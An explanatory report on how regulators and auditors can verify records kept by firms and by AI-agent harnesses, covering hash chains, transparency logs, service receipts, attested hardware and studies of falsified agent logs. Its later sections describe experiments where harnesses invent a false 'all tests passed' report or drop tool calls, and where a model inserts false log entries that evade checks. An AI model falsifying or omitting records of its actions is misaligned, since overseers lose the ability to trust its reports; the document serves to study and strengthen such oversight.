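Penalties for false records make lying riskier. Under a US law of 2002, 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The law can't reveal that a record is false, and it doesn't apply to honest mistakes. Large penalties haven't guaranteed complete records either. SIFMA counted nearly 100 SEC settlements over record storage during the Biden administration, with more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?*. Many involved "off-channel" messages, which are business messages that staff sent through apps or phones their firm didn't archive. Rule 17a-4 requires a storage system to check automatically that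 it stores records completely, but the system can't check for a message it never received.

Signed certifications make a named person answerable. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify that, as far as they know, its financial reports contain no material falsehood. Their signatures give no assurance about matters that subordinates hid from them, and robo-signing showed that a signature gives little assurance when the signer hasn't checked the document.

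Whistleblowers can report what a firm left out of its records, which inspecting the records alone won't reveal. The SEC pays them between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. But somebody inside the firm has to notice the problem and be willing to report it, so whistleblowers can't expose a software fault that no employee has spotted.

A surprise inspection denies the firm time to prepare. Crowe's *What Investment Advisers Should Ask About the Custody Rule* (2026) explains that the SEC's Custody Rule may require one for an adviser with custody of clients' assets. An independent accountant arrives unannounced and verifies that the assets exist. But the accountant could miss money that the adviser borrowed in March and put back before a visit in June, especially if the adviser also falsified the statements for the months in between.

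A firm's records can be checked against a counterparty's books without an inspector. Dealers in security-based swaps, contracts whose value depends on something like one company's shares or debt, must regularly compare their outstanding contracts with those of the dealers they trade with. Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep their written agreements on how they do this. If one dealer values a contract at $4 million and the other at $6 million, both will find out. The comparison can't detect a mistake that both have made or a false trade that both have agreed to record. It also can't check an internal memo, because a memo has no counterparty.

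### Analysis: when is a firm's own record enough?

None of these rules contains a general test, so this section offers analysis, not law. The factors that seem to matter most are what the writer gains from a false entry, how likely someone is to detect it, whether there is another witness, and how much harm an error would do.

The first two are linked, because the penalty needed to deter a false entry depends on the chance of getting caught. If a firm would gain $100,000 from a false entry and has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $2 million to make the lie unprofitable on average. With a 50 percent chance, a penalty above $200,000 would be enough. Another witness is useful because it raises the chance of getting caught, even if regulators seldom consult it. A broker who alters the record of a trade can't be sure that regulators will never see the other side's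 record.

Such calculations only apply to deliberate falsehoods. The Post Office could have fully believed Horizon's accounts and still have prosecuted innocent people. Regulators therefore have to consider separately the harm that errors could cause and the evidence that the system works, such as the test documents that the EMA demands from trial sponsors.

By this reasoning, a regulator can usually accept a broker's own record of its trades. The broker has a motive to falsify the record, but customers and other brokers have records of the same trades, and the audit trail helps catch an employee acting alone. The regulator can also accept a Medicare supplier's note that a patient asked for more supplies. The supplier gains from inventing the request and is unlikely to be caught, but each shipment costs Medicare fairly little and the patient could contradict the note. The case for accepting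 the note would weaken if such claims became expensive or if false claims became common.

For trial data, by contrast, an independent copy is worth its cost, because the sponsor may have a billion-dollar drug at stake, a careful change to the data could escape notice, and a mistake could harm patients long after approval.

The hardest case is a cloud company's account of its own outage, because the company has a motive to shift the blame and there is no other source that could expose a false account or replace it. The regulator can treat the account as unproven, but it will learn more if it arranges for a second record before the next outage.

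## How can a record be made checkable by someone who does not trust its keeper?

A cloud company may refuse to give its regulator every log entry, and the regulator couldn't read them all anyway. But the company can send the regulator a short code each evening, calculated from all the entries so far. If the company rewrites the log after an outage, the log no longer matches the code. A log that lets outsiders detect later changes in this way is called a *tamper-evident log*. It works even though the company writes every entry and owns every server, because the regulator holds the code. The code can't show whether the entries were true, or whether any were missing from the start.

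### Three payments

The code is a *hash*, a short value that a standard formula calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces a 32-byte hash whether the file is a one-line note or an entire trial database. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. The method is secure only if nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

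A *digital signature* ties a hash to whoever signed it. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An operator that holds the private key can sign a false replacement as easily as it signed the original. The signature still stops other people from forging entries in the operator's name and makes it hard for the operator to disown an entry later.

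In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an early entry changes every hash after it. Suppose a firm's AI agent pays suppliers, and the firm requires a person to approve any payment above $200. On Monday the agent pays $400, $260 and $900, and nobody approves the $260. SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so this example uses a simpler formula: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new payment in dollars, and keep the last three digits.

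| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 7 × 0 + 400 = 400 | 400 |
| 2 | $260 | 7 × 400 + 260 = 3,060 | 060 |
| 3 | $900 | 7 × 60 + 900 = 1,320 | 320 |

On Monday evening the firm sends the last fingerprint, 320, to its auditor, who keeps it as a *checkpoint*. On Thursday the firm discovers the missing approval and changes $260 to $160. If it changes nothing else, anyone can recalculate the second fingerprint, get 960 instead of the recorded 060, and see that something is wrong. So the firm also recalculates the rest of the chain, which leaves a consistent log that ends in 620. If the firm signs its entries, it signs the new ones too. The auditor can detect the change only because the log ended in 320 at Monday's checkpoint and now ends in 620.

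A firm that planned ahead would leave the $260 payment out of the log on Monday. The log would then contain two payments and end in 700, the auditor would receive 700, and every later check would succeed.

| What the firm does | Final fingerprint | Can an auditor tell from the log alone? | Does Monday's checkpoint help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes $260 to $160 | 320 | Yes, because the second fingerprint is wrong | The auditor doesn't need it |
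| Changes $260 to $160 and recalculates the chain | 620 | No | Yes, because the checkpoint was 320 |
| Never logs the $260 payment | 700 | No | No, because the checkpoint was also 700 |

The auditor or somebody else outside the firm has to hold the checkpoint. If the firm's IT department kept it, the firm could replace 320 with 620. The firm can still make any change it likes before it sends the checkpoint, so it has until the evening if checkpoints are daily and less than an hour if they are hourly.

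Checkpoints also reveal a deletion from the end of a log, which the chain alone can't do. If the firm deletes the $900 payment, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Toraman (2026) notes in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* that an auditor of agent records can detect a deletion between two records they receive, but not one after the last record they receive.

A checkpoint takes much less storage than a full copy, but an auditor can use it only to detect that something has changed. The investigator's copy of trial data also shows what the original entry was.

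The toy formula has an obvious weakness, since changing $260 to $1,260 leaves the fingerprint at 060. SHA-256 makes such matches impractical to find.

### Checking one entry among millions

To check an old entry in a hash chain against today's checkpoint, an auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the end. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. With eight entries, a computer hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to make four, then two, then one. The final hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

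To prove that the eighth entry is in the tree, the log's keeper supplies three hashes: one for the seventh entry, one for the fifth and sixth together, and one for the first four together. The auditor combines them with the hash of the eighth entry and checks that the result matches the root. For a tree of about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar *consistency proof* shows that Tuesday's tree still contains all of Monday's entries in the same order.

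*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general system for logs of this kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as a standard in June 2026. The system is usually called SCITT, for "Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust". Someone signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*, which adds it to a log that nobody may edit and returns a signed proof of registration. SCITT generalises an older system that logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

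The keeper of such a log could still cheat by running two versions and showing one to the regulator and the other to an insurer. Each version would pass every test on its own, so the standard requires a single sequence that everyone with access can see. Toraman points out that a proof of registration doesn't guarantee a single sequence by itself. Somebody also has to monitor the log and check that its successive roots are consistent, just as somebody has to compare the two copies of a trial's data.

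Neither a chain nor a tree proves when anything happened, because the operator can type any time into an entry. A *trusted timestamp* comes from an independent service, which signs the hash of a record together with the time on its own clock. This proves that the record existed by that time, but not that its contents are true. An operator that invents an approval on Thursday can't get a Monday timestamp for it, but it could have invented the approval on Monday and had it timestamped then.

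These protections can also weaken over time. Stockbrokers have to keep some records for six years, and Schrock (2026) warns in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* that somebody may find a way to attack the signature or hash formula in that time. The usual remedy is to timestamp the records again with a newer formula before the old one fails.

### The April 2026 draft for AI agents

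Emirdag's draft applies the SCITT system to AI agents and assigns writing, storing and checking records to different parties. The agent's operator writes and signs a record of each important action. An independent *evidence custodian* stores the records and may not delete, change or reorder them. Relying parties, such as regulators and insurers, should later be able to check the records without the operator's help.

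The draft links the records with this formula, in which ‖ means "followed by":

chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent identifier)

The content hash covers the record itself, for example the details of a $260 payment. The previous chain hash fixes the record's place in the sequence, and the first record uses 32 bytes of zeros instead. The formula also includes the time and the agent's identifier, so an auditor can check what time the operator gave for an action, and which agent it named, without reading the confidential contents. The formula leaves out the record's number, but the operator's signature covers it.

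When a record arrives, the custodian checks its signature, number and link to the previous record. It also checks that the operator's stated time of capture is within 300 seconds of submission. It then adds the record to its log and returns a signed receipt. If the custodian later rewrites the log, anyone holding an old receipt can expose the change.

A relying party runs similar checks. It recalculates the content hash and the chain hash, verifies the operator's signature, and confirms that the record's number is one higher than the previous record's. A record that passes is intact and in its original position. According to the draft, passing doesn't make the recorded action correct or legal.

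Numbering the records reveals only some omissions. If the operator numbers its records and number 58 gets lost on the way to the custodian, the custodian will notice the gap when number 59 arrives and must refuse number 59. But if the operator never writes a record of the $260 payment, the next payment becomes number 58 and there is no gap. The draft also lets the custodian number the records as they arrive, and then a lost record leaves no gap either. Emirdag argues that a gap would reveal suppression even if somebody had compromised the software that captures the actions, but that is true only if the software assigns the number before it drops the record.

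The time check has a similar limit. The custodian's clock restricts how far the operator can misstate the time of capture, but the operator also reports when the action took place, and the custodian cannot verify that time.

Under the draft, the operator must record every "material" action, such as moving money, changing a contract, opening regulated data or making a decision that seriously affects someone. The operator decides which actions meet that definition, much as a bank decides which of its functions are critical under DORA. The operator also assigns the agents' identifiers, each of which has a separate chain. It could run an agent that has no chain, and the custodian would have nothing to compare for that agent.

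The draft's protection depends on the custodian being honest and independent. Emirdag calls the guarantees "void" if one company is both operator and custodian, and acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can invent or suppress anything. The custodian must have no financial interest in the agent's behaviour. But its obvious customer is the operator, so it might face the same pressure to please a client as the consultants who reviewed foreclosures.

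The custodian can do its job without seeing much confidential data, because the operator can replace each sensitive detail with a hash before signing. But a plain hash doesn't protect a detail with few possible values, such as a customer's date of birth, because someone could hash every possible date until one matched.

Emirdag's proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. He published only one version, and no successor seems to have appeared since it expired. His company, VERIDIC, also keeps editorial control of the underlying record format until a neutral committee takes over, according to its *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026).

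Others are working on the same problem. Toraman's draft dates from August, and Mih (2026) published another revision of *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* on 24 November. Mih's format separates actions the agent attempted from results somebody observed, so an operator can't present a payment request as a completed payment. It also requires records of refusals and errors, since a log of successes alone can't show that a safeguard ever stopped anything. These too are individual drafts, and a regulator who wanted to require a format for agent records today would have no agreed standard to choose.

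### Receipts from the service that acted

When the agent pays a supplier, the bank can act as a *second writer*, a party outside the operator's control that separately records the same event. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello, in which every service an agent uses signs a receipt for what the agent asked it to do.

When the agent contacts the bank, it presents a digital permit that includes its owner's public encryption key. The bank handles the request and writes a receipt with the action type, result, time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the bank's own key, and sends it to a public log. The owner can later search the log for all receipts linked to that permit.

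This would catch the omission that the checkpoint missed. If the firm left the $260 payment out of its log, the public log would still contain the bank's receipt, which the firm couldn't forge or alter without the bank's key. Dealers who compare their outstanding contracts get the same kind of protection from each other's books. An auditor could already ask for a bank's statements, so the receipts would add more for services that don't keep lasting records of what each customer's agent did.

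On a laptop, creating each 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time. Checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. Figuera tested the system with an imitation log and did not measure the delay in submitting receipts to a real one. That delay need not hold up the agent, because a service could answer it first and submit the receipt afterwards.

The greater obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A regulator could require receipts, or payment companies could make them a condition of settling a transaction, but neither has happened.

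The owner also has to trust the directory that lists the services' public keys, and at least one of the services must be honest. Someone who steals a service's key can sign false receipts and backdate them. Figuera's remedy is to judge receipts by when they were added to the public log, because the thief doesn't control that time. Receipts logged after the service cancels its key are invalid, but forgeries logged before then can still pass.

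Some actions would leave no receipt because they involve no outside service, such as an agent deleting a file on the firm's computer. A service could also collude with the operator. The public log could withhold receipts, returning ten when it holds twenty, and those ten would still pass the checks. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services send receipts to several logs.

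The encryption creates a further problem for a regulator. Figuera mainly wants to protect the agent's owner from a faulty agent and from whoever hosts it. When the owner is the firm under investigation, only that firm can read the receipts. A regulator with the permit could count the receipts and see which services signed them, but the firm might say it had lost its decryption key. Figuera suggests encrypting a second copy for a regulator, which would solve this, but hasn't built that feature.

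### Records from attested hardware

The firm could instead run its logging software in a protected area, available on some processors, that even the firm can't secretly alter. When software starts there, the processor calculates a hash of the code and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Engineers call this *remote attestation*.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes how an auditor would use a processor's report to check a firm's records. The firm publishes the hash of the approved software, and the auditor compares it with the hash in the report. The report also identifies a signing key that only the protected software can use. The auditor then checks that this key signed each record and that the records appear in a Merkle tree whose root an outsider has witnessed.

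If the firm changed its software to skip payments above $200, the hash in the report would change and the auditor would notice. A custodian in Emirdag's system couldn't detect this, because it receives only what the operator submits. The two approaches work well together. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses attestation as evidence of where a record came from and a transparency log so that no one can deny the record exists. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a record format designed to work with both.

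Attestation doesn't stop someone from making a payment outside the protected software. The firm could reduce this risk by storing the bank password only in the protected area, so that every payment had to go through the logging software. Someone could still open a second account or obtain another password, but the bank would have a record of that.

The approved software may also be wrong. Attestation could have shown that the Post Office was running the official version of Horizon, but that version contained the bugs. Morrow argues in *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* that attestation can establish that a system is trustworthy at a particular moment, but not that it performed the action it claims. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safety package that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. An auditor who attested only the package would have missed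 this, so the attestation must also cover the settings in use.

The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected areas by observing side effects such as timing, and anyone who obtained the attestation keys could sign false reports. The firm also needs suitable hardware. Every software update changes the hash, so someone has to review and approve the new version. If an agent's software changes every week, this review could cost more than the processors, though Ghanem and Al-Bander don't estimate the cost.

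### Grading the evidence and the auditor

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 according to who could tamper with it undetected. They grade control of the auditor separately.

| Grade | Evidence | Control of the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent or its operators review themselves |
| 1 | Logs that the agent's provider controls | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line |
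| 2 | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses | A separate organisation that the audited firm hires and pays |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware, or a mathematical proof of what the model computed | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |

At grade 1 the agent can't secretly edit its record, but the provider can. At grade 2 nobody can secretly change a record once it is in the log, although the provider can still submit a false one. Grade 3 is meant to prevent false records as well, as long as nobody has broken into the hardware.

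Emirdag's system would probably reach grade 2 with an independent custodian. A receipt signed by the bank would also be grade 2 under these rules, because it doesn't come from attested hardware. That seems too low, because the firm can't fabricate the receipt without the bank's key. For payments, the receipt therefore gives much of the protection that defines grade 3.

Grading independence and evidence separately helps explain what went wrong in the foreclosure reviews. The consultants would get a 2 for independence. If the regulators had appointed and paid them, they would have got a 3, but the servicers' own files would still have been grade 1 evidence at best. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore give an audit the lowest of its grades. They add a third scale for whether an AI auditor shares a model or other software with the system it audits, because two copies of the same model are likely to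 miss the same faults.

They also built a mathematical model of how these weaknesses combine. In one modeled case, a firm's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. The team finds and reports 5.9 percent of the faults that the first agent missed and that such logs could reveal. It finds none of the faults that the logs could not reveal, such as an operator rewriting the log.

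Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the 5.9 percent from values they chose, not from measurements of real audits. They assumed that 90 percent of the first agent's misses have a cause that both agents share, so the second agent misses those faults too. The second agent catches nearly all the rest, or 9.9 percent of the first agent's misses. They also assumed a 60 percent chance that the team reports what it finds, which reduces the 9.9 percent to 5.9 percent. Other plausible values give results from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. The model also leaves out any faults that the human auditors would find through their own tests, so the result is weak evidence of how well a real audit team would perform.

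The result for rewritten logs doesn't depend on those percentages. If the provider can rewrite its log without leaving a trace, even an auditor appointed by the regulator can't detect the change from the log.

A high evidence grade can still mislead because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, an intact record may be incomplete. Their best example comes from Certisyn, a company that checks whether web pages have changed. It had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 addresses it monitored because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, its software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. Certisyn could produce a correct hash of that part on attested hardware, then sign and timestamp it, but the hash would prove nothing about the rest of the page.

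Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a scope statement that specifies whether the software finished reading, what it was supposed to cover, and what it left out and why. Without one, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the record covers.

For the supplier payments, the firm might claim that its log covers all payments from one account on Monday, except two test payments. The firm would write this claim itself, so the claim could be as false as the log. But it would give the auditor something definite to compare with the bank statement, where a $260 payment would stand out.

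## Can an outsider check the log an AI agent's software writes?

An AI model can't open a file or send an email by itself. A program called an *agent harness* passes the model's requests to the right tools, returns the results, and usually writes the log of the run. If the agent causes damage, that log may be the only evidence an investigator has. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider can check it.

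### What sixteen harnesses keep

The researchers examined the source code of sixteen harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an audit log that the harness only added to, and one of those logs had a checksum that the harness calculated itself. The other thirteen kept no such log.

An AI model did the reading and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit to the remaining product, aider. Human judges then reviewed only the disputed verdict and sided with the first model. The audit left out products with private source code, such as Claude Code.

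Adding a hash chain to a harness would be fairly easy. To see how much it would help, the researchers added one to aider and then made aider falsify its log. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check because aider had hashed the false versions.

SWE-agent, another widely used harness, left tool calls out of its log without being prompted to. It accepts one call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused them and asked for a single call, but logged neither the calls nor its refusal. It did the same when a call contained a setting it didn't recognise. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the log was missing at least one call. Of the model's 412 calls, 37 were missing. Of these, 21 were sent simultaneously, 14 contained the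 unrecognised setting, and 2 remain unexplained.

SWE-agent didn't run the calls it rejected, so these gaps mostly hide actions the model attempted. An investigator may still need to know about those attempts. If a model issues a call to delete a database and the harness rejects it only because of its formatting, the log should still record the call.

How often SWE-agent's logs were misleading depended on the model. The researchers' checks found misleading logs in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The checks missed another four with GPT-5.5, for a total of 19. A firm that tests its logging and then switches to a new model may therefore have to test the logging again.

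### What readers noticed

In the main experiment, the researchers ran five harnesses twice on each of fourteen programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents and six came from a standard benchmark. The researchers then repeated all 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 with GPT-5.5, using three of the harnesses.

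Three AI models read the logs of the first 140 runs, along with the failed test from before each run and the final changes to the code. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault in 91 percent of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 percent. With only the final code, none managed more than 17 percent. Human volunteers read one log for each of 14 tasks, and a majority named the fault correctly in 11 of them.

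Readers were much worse at noticing when a log was wrong. The researchers copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three human volunteers, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it also flagged 42 percent of the unaltered logs. The researchers had refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, couldn't reliably pick the altered one, so clumsier tampering would be easier to spot. Stronger models than these three now exist and would probably do better.

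A better reader seems to help less with omissions. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude caught the invented paragraph all 14 times, perhaps because the log contained no output from the tests the paragraph described.

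The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude labeled 87 percent of its quotations this way when the correct figure was 69, Gemini 96 percent when it was 41, and DeepSeek 94 percent when it was 48. Even the correct figures include tool output that the harness recorded, and only 16 to 22 percent of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. A regulator that used AI models to review logs in bulk therefore couldn't rely on the models' own account of how well supported their conclusions were.

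### Comparing two accounts of the same run

A harness has to contact the model and act on the computer it runs on. The researchers recorded both in a separate *ledger* that the harness couldn't edit. One program relayed all traffic to the model and logged every request and reply, while another logged every process that started and every file that changed.

They then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions, one message, tool call or tool result at a time. Anything in the ledger but missing from the log is an omission, which is how they discovered SWE-agent's missing calls. The harness invented or rewrote any entry that appears only in the log. For example, the paragraph aider added about the tests had no match because the ledger ended with the model's real reply. The comparison exposed every falsehood in aider's 28 false logs.

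A harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error messages, so the comparison needs a list of exemptions. It is easy to fool yourself by adding exemptions until the false alarms disappear. On 115 pairs of logs from the DeepSeek runs, the comparison found 109 of the alterations. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exemptions named in advance, but just one after the researchers had read the logs and added more exemptions.

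The GPT-5.5 runs were a fairer test because the researchers fixed every rule before those logs existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for invented or rewritten entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because these were SWE-agent logs with calls missing. When the researchers compared unaltered logs with the ledger from a different task, they flagged every one, so the rules weren't simply too lax to flag anything.

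The researchers tested the two remaining harnesses later, under the same rules. They report finding 52 of 56 alterations, with no false alarms from the check for inventions. The 52 includes a correction, because the script they had registered couldn't properly read one harness's database and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. Without the correction, the total would be 47.

The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 logs. The check caught all 65 entries that used new text. It missed the other 35, which copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because it only tested whether the sentence had ever appeared in the ledger. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

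### What the ledger misses

A harness could send the model the same false information that it writes in its log, and then the record of model traffic would contain it too. In 14 runs, the researchers altered a harness to report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the log. Tests failed in 11 of those runs, and the other half of the ledger exposed the false report each time because it had recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. It raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

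An exit code doesn't show what a program printed, though. This matters for the last tool result of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test was a rewrite of such a result. The comparison also doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes. Even when the ledger confirms that the model reported something, the report may be false.

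The main assumption is that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In a company, that would usually be the operator, which could rewrite both the ledger and the log. To address this, the researchers asked the model's provider, OpenAI, for its own stored copies of the calls. All 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 test matched exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. These copies also don't cover what the agent did on the operator's computer. When an AI developer runs agents on its own model, the provider and the operator are the same company.

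Storage and delay don't look like serious obstacles. The ledger needs to hold only slightly more data than the logs, although the researchers' version stored almost three times as much. That version delayed each model call by about a millisecond. But the tasks were all programming jobs of at most seven minutes, with one operator and one planted change per log, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days across many systems.

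### Why one exception is enough

Zhao approaches the problem from theory, with a proof that no method of reading an operator's own log can establish that every action complied with a policy. The proof needs a precise claim to work on. An *auditable claim* specifies four things before anybody looks at the evidence:

- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the records needed, who writes each one, and that the auditor can obtain them;
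- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "our agent is safe" specifies none of these, and neither does "a person approves every external email", the claim made by Zhao's invented firm. Zhao rewrites the firm's claim to cover every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026, under version 3 of a policy called P-7. The policy requires that, before each email is sent, a signed-in person approves a permission that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. One permission can cover a batch of documents. The new claim is narrower because it ignores emails without attachments, but an auditor can test it.

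The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that an email broke the policy. It is *supported* if they show that the auditor has seen every email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework from the same group, judged individual actions, so it didn't need evidence that no action was missing.

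In March the mail gateway logged four such emails from the agent's account.

| Email | Agent's log | Permission server's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent 4 March | Names a permission | Approved three seconds before the agent's entry, for the same recipient and attachment | Complied |
| Sent 6 March to a press address | Has only a confirmation in the chat window | Complete, with no matching permission | Broke the policy |
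| Third email | Names no permission | Lost for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching permission | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The press email contradicts the claim about March, regardless of what happened with the other three emails. The log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but the fourth email is missing from it.

The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter those records. If an independent writer logs an approval from someone's account, the proof assumes that person gave it. The auditor's method must also be *sound*, meaning it never supports a false claim or contradicts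 a true one.

Suppose an agent sent two emails in March, both with permission, and logged them. In a second case, it also sent a third email without permission and didn't log it. The claim that the agent sent no email without permission in March is true in the first case and false in the second, but the log is identical. An auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both cases. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help, because the third email never entered the log.

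The same reasoning explains why a single exception can refute the claim. If reliable records show that the agent sent the press email, and a complete list of permissions contains none that covers it, the claim is false in every version of March that fits those records, so finding more records can't make it true. Refuting the claim therefore also depends on completeness, but only the list of permissions has to be complete, and only for the period when somebody could have approved the email.

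Dai and colleagues made a harness invent log entries, which Zhao assumes doesn't happen. The impossibility result holds without that assumption, because dropping it only adds more histories that would produce the same log. The refutation becomes less secure, because people share the agent's email account, and identifying the agent as the sender of the press email depends on the agent's own entry. Still, few firms would invent evidence against themselves.

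A bigger problem is that the firm would have done better to leave the press email out of the agent's log. The gateway would still show a delivery from the shared account, but nothing would show who sent it, and the verdict would become "undecidable". Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each message. A regulator could also count an undecidable verdict against the firm, just as Medicare won't pay for a wheelchair when nobody's notes show that the patient needed one.

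The proof is about certainty, which auditors rarely have. A log of a thousand approved emails, kept by tested software, can still make it likely that the firm complied. But the proof does mean that an auditor who relies on an operator's log alone is assuming that nothing is missing. Zhao leaves out sampling and how large an error must be to matter, both of which a professional auditor would consider. He also hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

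### If the second writer works for the same firm

Zhao counts the mail gateway and the permission server as independent because other teams in the firm run them. But when a regulator doubts the firm itself, those teams are part of the audited party too. That leaves no independent writer, so by Zhao's proof the claim can't be supported.

The firm's records could still contradict the claim. A firm trying to mislead a regulator would have no reason to delete a permission that cleared it or add a delivery that incriminated it.

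Financial auditors treat independence as a matter of degree. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the board that oversees auditors of American listed companies (the PCAOB), ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. But it lets auditors use the company's own information if they test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. For the March emails, an auditor could find out whether the agent's team can edit the gateway's log, then send test emails and check that they appear in it.

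The standard also covers outside records that reach the auditor through the company, such as a bank statement sent as a file. The auditor has to understand where the file came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. These requirements apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The FHA is similarly concerned about who has handled a payslip, but it bans some documents, whereas the audit standard requires tests.

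Many products for recording agents' actions have the same weakness as the firm's gateway. Figuera describes several that sign receipts at the operator's own gateway or proxy. Those receipts can expose a misbehaving agent, but they don't guard against the operator, who controls the key. An outsider could, with little effort, make the gateway's log harder to falsify by holding daily checkpoints of it, since the firm would then have to falsify an entry before it knew which email would cause trouble. For a disputed email, the auditor could also ask the recipient for their copy, which the firm can't delete.

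### If the action leaves no outside trace

When an agent reads or deletes a file on the firm's own computer, no outside service can issue a receipt for it. Zhao's proof applies directly, because a forbidden action could happen without changing any independent record.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system with the same limit. Computers that don't trust each other log their messages and check each other's logs, but they can expose a fault only if it eventually affects a computer that is working correctly. If one computer breaks the rules and the only computer that witnessed it conceals this, the others cannot detect the fault. Haeberlen and colleagues considered such hidden faults to be of little practical importance because the faulty computers appear correct to all the others. That is sensible for a shared file system, but an AI agent that reads a patient's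 medical notes without permission harms the patient even if no other computer is affected.

The alternative is to put the second writer inside the firm, at points the agent can't avoid. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders at five such points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to the agent's memory, and handoffs of work to another agent. Each recorder keeps its signing key in protected hardware, numbers its entries, and continuously publishes hashes to a public log. As in Emirdag's draft, a gap in the numbering shows that an entry was removed, but an action that bypasses the recorders leaves no gap.

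An auditor therefore needs evidence that no route bypassed the logging program. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness so that it could connect only to that program over the network, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A firm could do the same and use attested hardware to show an outsider that the restrictions were in place.

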